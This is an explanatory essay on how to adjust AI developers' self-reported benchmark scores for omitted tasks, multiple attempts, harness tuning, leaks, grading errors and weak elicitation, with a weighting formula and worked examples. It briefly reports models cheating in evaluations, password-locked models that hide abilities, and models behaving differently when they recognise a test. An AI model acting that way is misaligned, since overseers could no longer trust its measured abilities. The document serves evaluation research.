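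The wording of a post can make a score seem to support a broader claim than it does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says GPT-5 excels at long tasks with tools and cites its score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a customer-service test. A table further down lists 81.1% for the retail part and 62.6% for the airline part, where the older o3 did slightly better, at 64.8%. The telecom score may be accurate, but the average of the three parts, 80%, is a better starting point for a claim about customer service in general.

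### Correcting the score step by step

The first adjustment is for omitted tasks. If the developer reports 80% on 477 of the 500 tasks, the model solved about 382. Its score on the full set would be 76.3% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and 80.9% if it solved them all. The 76.3% is a lower bound, and is the right figure to use only if the developer dropped tasks because the model failed them.

GPT-5's 74.9% also comes from 477 tasks, so its score on all 500 would be between 71.5% and 76.1%. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name and explained that their solutions did not reliably pass on its machines. That reason is unrelated to GPT-5, and anyone can look up how other models did on those tasks, so the score needs almost no correction for leaving them out.

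The next step is to convert the score to one attempt per task. An exact conversion requires the results for each task, but the overall score is enough to calculate a range. If the 80% is a pass@5 score and the attempts are independent, the pass@1 score is between 28% and 80%. It is 28% if every task is equally hard for the model, because 1 − 0.72⁵ is about 0.8, and 80% if the model always solves the same 80% of tasks. Because the range is so wide, it is better to look for a published pass@1 score than to guess. No conversion is necessary if the harness picks among several attempts without the answer key and customers get the same harness.

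The next step is to compare the developer's harness with the one the reader will use. The 15-point swing in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* is too extreme to use as a standard deduction. A customer who will use the developer's own coding product doesn't need to correct for the harness. For everyone else, an outsider's score in a plain harness is a better guide than any fixed deduction.

Tuning on the test tasks needs its own correction. If staff ran twenty equally good prompts once each and picked the best, luck would add an expected 2.4 points to the imaginary model's score. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it gave GPT-5 a short prompt to check its solutions thoroughly, and that the same prompt did not help o3. The footnote doesn't include how many other prompts staff tried, or on which tasks.

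The next step is to look for results on a test that the developer could not see, or one newer than the model's training data. These tests usually differ in difficulty from public ones, so a score of 44% on a private test can't be averaged with 80% on a public one. Readers can instead find several models that match the new model on the private test, and look up what outsiders measured for them on SWE-bench Verified. If three such models scored 66%, 70% and 74%, then 70% is a reasonable independent estimate for the new model.

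Readers can also use an index that combines many tests to find comparable models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind its capabilities index, which covers 264 models. SWE-bench Verified is one of them, so the index isn't fully independent of it, though one test among so many should have little influence.

Outside results also deserve some skepticism. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, argues that a claim about a model's ability, if made without details of elicitation, applies only to one test setup. Models that fail without tools often succeed when given good ones, so a low outside score may mean the evaluator didn't draw out the model's full ability. A newer test may also be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro and stopped recommending it.

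The last check is on the grading. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so some passes may not show the ability they appear to. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, OpenAI replaced the default model grader with a newer one because it found that the default often marked answers wrongly. The change may well have made the scores more accurate, but it also makes them hard to compare with scores from the default grader.

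If the developer publishes its records, a reader can check a random sample of passes and failures. If a tenth of each are wrongly graded, a score of 80% falls to 74%. If the reader checks only 50 passes, that correction could easily be off by three points.

### Correcting each fault once

These steps overlap, so subtracting separately for every fault discounts the result too much. For example, if an outsider gets a lower score for the model on the same benchmark, the gap may already include the effect of the developer's lucky prompt. The table lists what each kind of evidence already covers.

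| Evidence | Faults it already corrects for |
|---|---|
| The developer's own score on all 500 tasks | Omitted tasks |
| An outsider's single-attempt run of all 500 tasks in another harness | Omitted tasks, extra attempts, lucky prompts, a harness fitted to the test |
| Fresh tasks of matched difficulty | Leaked answers, prompts fitted to the old tasks |
| A regraded random sample of passes and failures | Lenient tests, unfair tests, cheating that reviewers can spot |
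| Maintainers' verdicts on the repairs | Lenient tests, and code that works but is badly written |

Leaks are the fault people most often correct for at the wrong step. If the three comparison models also trained on the leaked repairs, their scores of 66% to 74% are inflated by roughly as much as the new model's. The 70% is then an estimate of what an outsider would measure on this benchmark, leaks included. Subtracting 5 points for leaks from the developer's score alone would mean averaging a corrected score with uncorrected ones. The correction has to come after the averaging, and only if the claim is about ability on new bugs.

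The size of the correction also has to be based on the developer's method, not its result. Turner and colleagues recommend judging bias without seeing a study's results where possible. If the developer reports 80% and an outside estimate is 70%, a reader might conclude that the developer must have added ten points. Averaging the corrected result with the outside estimate would then count the outside estimate twice.

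### Combining the score with outside evidence

After these steps, the reader has a reported score, a guess at its bias, and an independent estimate. The formula for combining them is

estimate = *w*(*y* − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where *y* is the reported score, *b* is the expected bias and *m* is the estimate from independent tests. The weight on the developer's score is

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*² + *u*²),

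where *t*, *s* and *u* are the uncertainties of *m*, *y* and *b*, each as a standard deviation. This is the usual way to average two independent estimates of the same quantity, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The corrected score *y* − *b* has variance *s*² + *u*² because both the score and the correction can be wrong, and *m* has variance *t*². The result has a standard deviation of √(*w*(*s*² + *u*²)).

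For the developer that reports 80% on 477 tasks, *y* is 80. The goal is to estimate what an outsider would measure on all 500 tasks with one attempt at each. The bias *b* might total 4 points, with 2.4 for a lucky prompt, 1 for a prompt that suits these particular tasks, and 0.6 for the omitted tasks, guessing that the model would have solved about two-thirds of them.

To find *u*, a reader can use a question from Turner and colleagues, who asked their assessors to mark a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the bias as not. They chose a range of moderate confidence because people judge these better than nearly certain ones. If a reader marks a range of 0 to 8 points for what the developer's methods added, the middle of the range gives *b* = 4 and half its width gives *u* = 4.

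The comparison models give *m* = 70. Their scores have a standard deviation of 4, and *t* = 5 allows for imperfect matching. A single run of the imaginary model varies by 1.3 points, so *s* = 2 is slightly larger than needed. Then *w* = 25/45, or 0.56, and the estimate is 0.56 × 76 + 0.44 × 70 = 73.3, give or take 3.3.

Much of this depends on judgement, as the table shows by changing one input at a time:

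| Change | Estimate | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 3.3 |
| No expected bias (*b* = 0) | 75.6 | 3.3 |
| Twice the expected bias (*b* = 8) | 71.1 | 3.3 |
| Bias known within a point (*u* = 1) | 75.0 | 2.0 |
| Bias very uncertain (*u* = 8) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Weak outside evidence (*t* = 10) | 75.0 | 4.1 |
| Lower outside estimate (*m* = 60) | 68.9 | 3.3 |

Each point of assumed bias lowers the estimate by 0.56 points. Two reasonable people who choose *b* = 0 and *b* = 8 will get estimates 4.5 points apart, which is more than many of the leads developers announce. Both should publish their inputs along with the answer.

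The row with *m* = 60 is suspect. The corrected score is 76, so the two estimates differ by 16 points, while their combined uncertainty is √45, or 6.7 points. A difference of more than twice the uncertainty suggests a mistake or that the two numbers measure different things. It is more sensible to find out which than to average them. The average of o3's 25% and 10% on FrontierMath, for instance, would describe neither version of o3.

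Percentage points are also a poor unit for discounts near the ends of the scale. Taking 4 points off a score of 97% would more than double the failure rate, from 3% to 7%. Discounting the odds of success works better. Going from 80% to 76% multiplies the odds by 0.79, and the same factor lowers 97% to about 96.2%.

The approach has a longer history outside AI. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest, the chosen option tends to disappoint even if every estimate was unbiased. They proposed pulling the estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. In medicine, *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes weights of a similar form by Spiegelhalter and Best, who gave randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2, based only on the type of study.

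Turner and colleagues applied their version to eight studies of an injection that prevents a complication in later pregnancies. Four assessors judged each bias, and the adjustment moved the combined estimate by only about 10% but almost tripled its variance. Adjusting benchmark scores is likely to have a similar effect. If nobody knows how many prompts a team tried, the correction should mostly add uncertainty to the score.

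Medical researchers can also use measurements of bias from large collections of trials. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) combine such measurements with experts' opinions about the trial at hand in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*. In AI, the measurements cover only a few benchmarks and a few dozen models, so discounts have to rely more on expert opinion.

### From a score to a ranking or a job

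When a self-run result ranks two models, the correction applies to the lead. Suppose the developer's model scores 80% and its rival 76%, but the developer tried twenty prompts on its own model and ran the rival once. About 2.4 points of the lead are then luck, and the remaining 1.6 are about the size of the noise, so the lead isn't established. If the developer instead copied the 76% from the rival's launch post, that score probably benefited from lucky prompts too. The expected bias in the lead is then close to zero, but the lead is more uncertain because the two harnesses differ.

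A claim about real work needs one more adjustment. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, after correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency. Subtracting 24 points from the 73.3% estimate gives 49%. But the gap might be proportional instead. METR's figures imply that maintainers would accept about 33 repairs for every 58 that pass the tests, which would reduce 73.3% to 42%. The data don't show which adjustment is better for a stronger model.

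The gap also varied by project and was, for example, about 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx. Testing a model on 50 of a company's own bugs will reveal more about whether it can repair that company's software than refining this conversion will.

### When to discount little

A score on a simple public test needs almost no discount if outsiders have already reproduced it and the claim is only about the score. GPQA Diamond is the best example. If the developer reports 80% and an outsider measures 79%, *m* is 79, *t* is perhaps 2, and a reader could set *b* to 0 and *u* to 1. The estimate is then 79.4%, which is too close to the reported score for the difference to matter.

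An independent rerun can confirm a score, but it can't fix a flawed test. In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with DeepSeek and OpenAI models above 96%. Vals AI ran them all in the same plain harness, so no developer's harness explains the scores. But Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI's audit left only 418 without a serious known flaw, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Its score is probably right but is weak evidence of how the model would handle new bugs. The top three models are also only four tasks apart, so their order means very little.

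### When to mark a score up

A developer may prefer a low score on some tests. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. Poor elicitation on these tests benefits the developer, whether or not anyone intends it.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) includes examples of scores that differed depending on who ran the test or how it was scored. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several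 attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they can't show how common the problem is. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and DeepMind raised its own score on its own initiative. Still, the gaps are much larger than the few points at stake in most launch posts.

The threat determines which of DeepMind's two figures is more relevant. A hacker who can see immediately whether an attack worked can try ten times, so a score for several attempts is appropriate. Someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks, so a single-attempt score is more relevant. For tests of dangerous abilities, the reader should therefore reverse the earlier conversion to a single attempt whenever failures are easy to notice and have little consequence for the attacker.

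A score that looks low may also lack a point of comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

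Token budgets can also hide ability. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that recent models succeed more often on hacking tasks when evaluators let them use more tokens. The institute later reported the same problem with fixed budgets in several other fields. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 40 to 50 days when each model had 50 million tokens, and every 67 to 91 days on a smaller budget. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

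METR's 2024 guidelines give evaluators a way to decide which failures to forgive. They divide failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious* failures, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a crashed tool, are easy to fix, so evaluators should fix or forgive them.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test.
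- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. Evaluators can forgive these, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and then count what remains as real.

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks on a test of dangerous abilities. A reviewer reads the 70 failures and finds 12 spurious ones, 8 tradeoffs and 50 real ones. Counting the spurious failures as passes raises the score to 42%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 50%. Both figures may be too high, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Rerunning the 12 spurious failures after fixing their causes would give a better estimate.

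METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to find one. Evaluators can also test their methods on a *password-locked* model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods don't recover the hidden ability, they may also miss abilities that nobody knows about. METR calls the guidelines informed guesses because it had not run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

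Refusals are a special case because they can be deliberate. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies report results before and after they add safeguards. The score with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. The score without them is closer to what someone could get by stealing a copy of the model or finding a way around the safeguards. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

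The same formula works for these tests, with a negative *b*. For the score of 30% on 100 tasks, *s* is 5. If weak elicitation probably hid between 0 and 20 points, *b* is −10 and *u* is 10. If independent tests suggest 45%, with *t* = 10, the estimate is 43%, give or take 7. A decision about safety should use a figure higher than 43%, since missing a dangerous ability usually does more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. There is about a one in twenty chance that the true figure is above 55%, and a cautious reader would plan for that.

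Even a careful upward correction can't show that an ability is absent, because a failure shows only that the model didn't do the task in that setup. An honest pass does show that the model can do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

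The incentive to score low on safety tests has weakened in at least one field, biology. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and rely on safeguards instead. A company that already has safeguards in place gains less from a low score. In fields where a company lacks them, the reader should compare the safety report with the launch post. If the same model got many attempts and a large budget on the coding benchmark but one attempt and a small budget on the hacking test, the coding score may need marking down and the hacking score marking up.

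### Questions to ask of a reported score

When a report leaves one of these questions unanswered, the reader should usually widen *u* and leave *b* unchanged, because a missing detail doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low.

1. Is the claim about a score, a ranking or ability at real work?
2. Would the developer rather have a high number or a low one?
3. Did it test the version that customers get, and were the safeguards on?
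4. Which tasks did it leave out, and did it decide before or after the first run?
5. How many attempts did the model get at each task, and how did the developer choose which one counted?
6. On which tasks did staff tune the harness, and did rival models get the same effort?
7. Was the score still rising when the token budget ran out?
8. Has anyone read a random sample of both passes and failures?
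9. What did outsiders measure, on this test and on tests the developer couldn't see?
10. Which other benchmarks did the developer run and not report?
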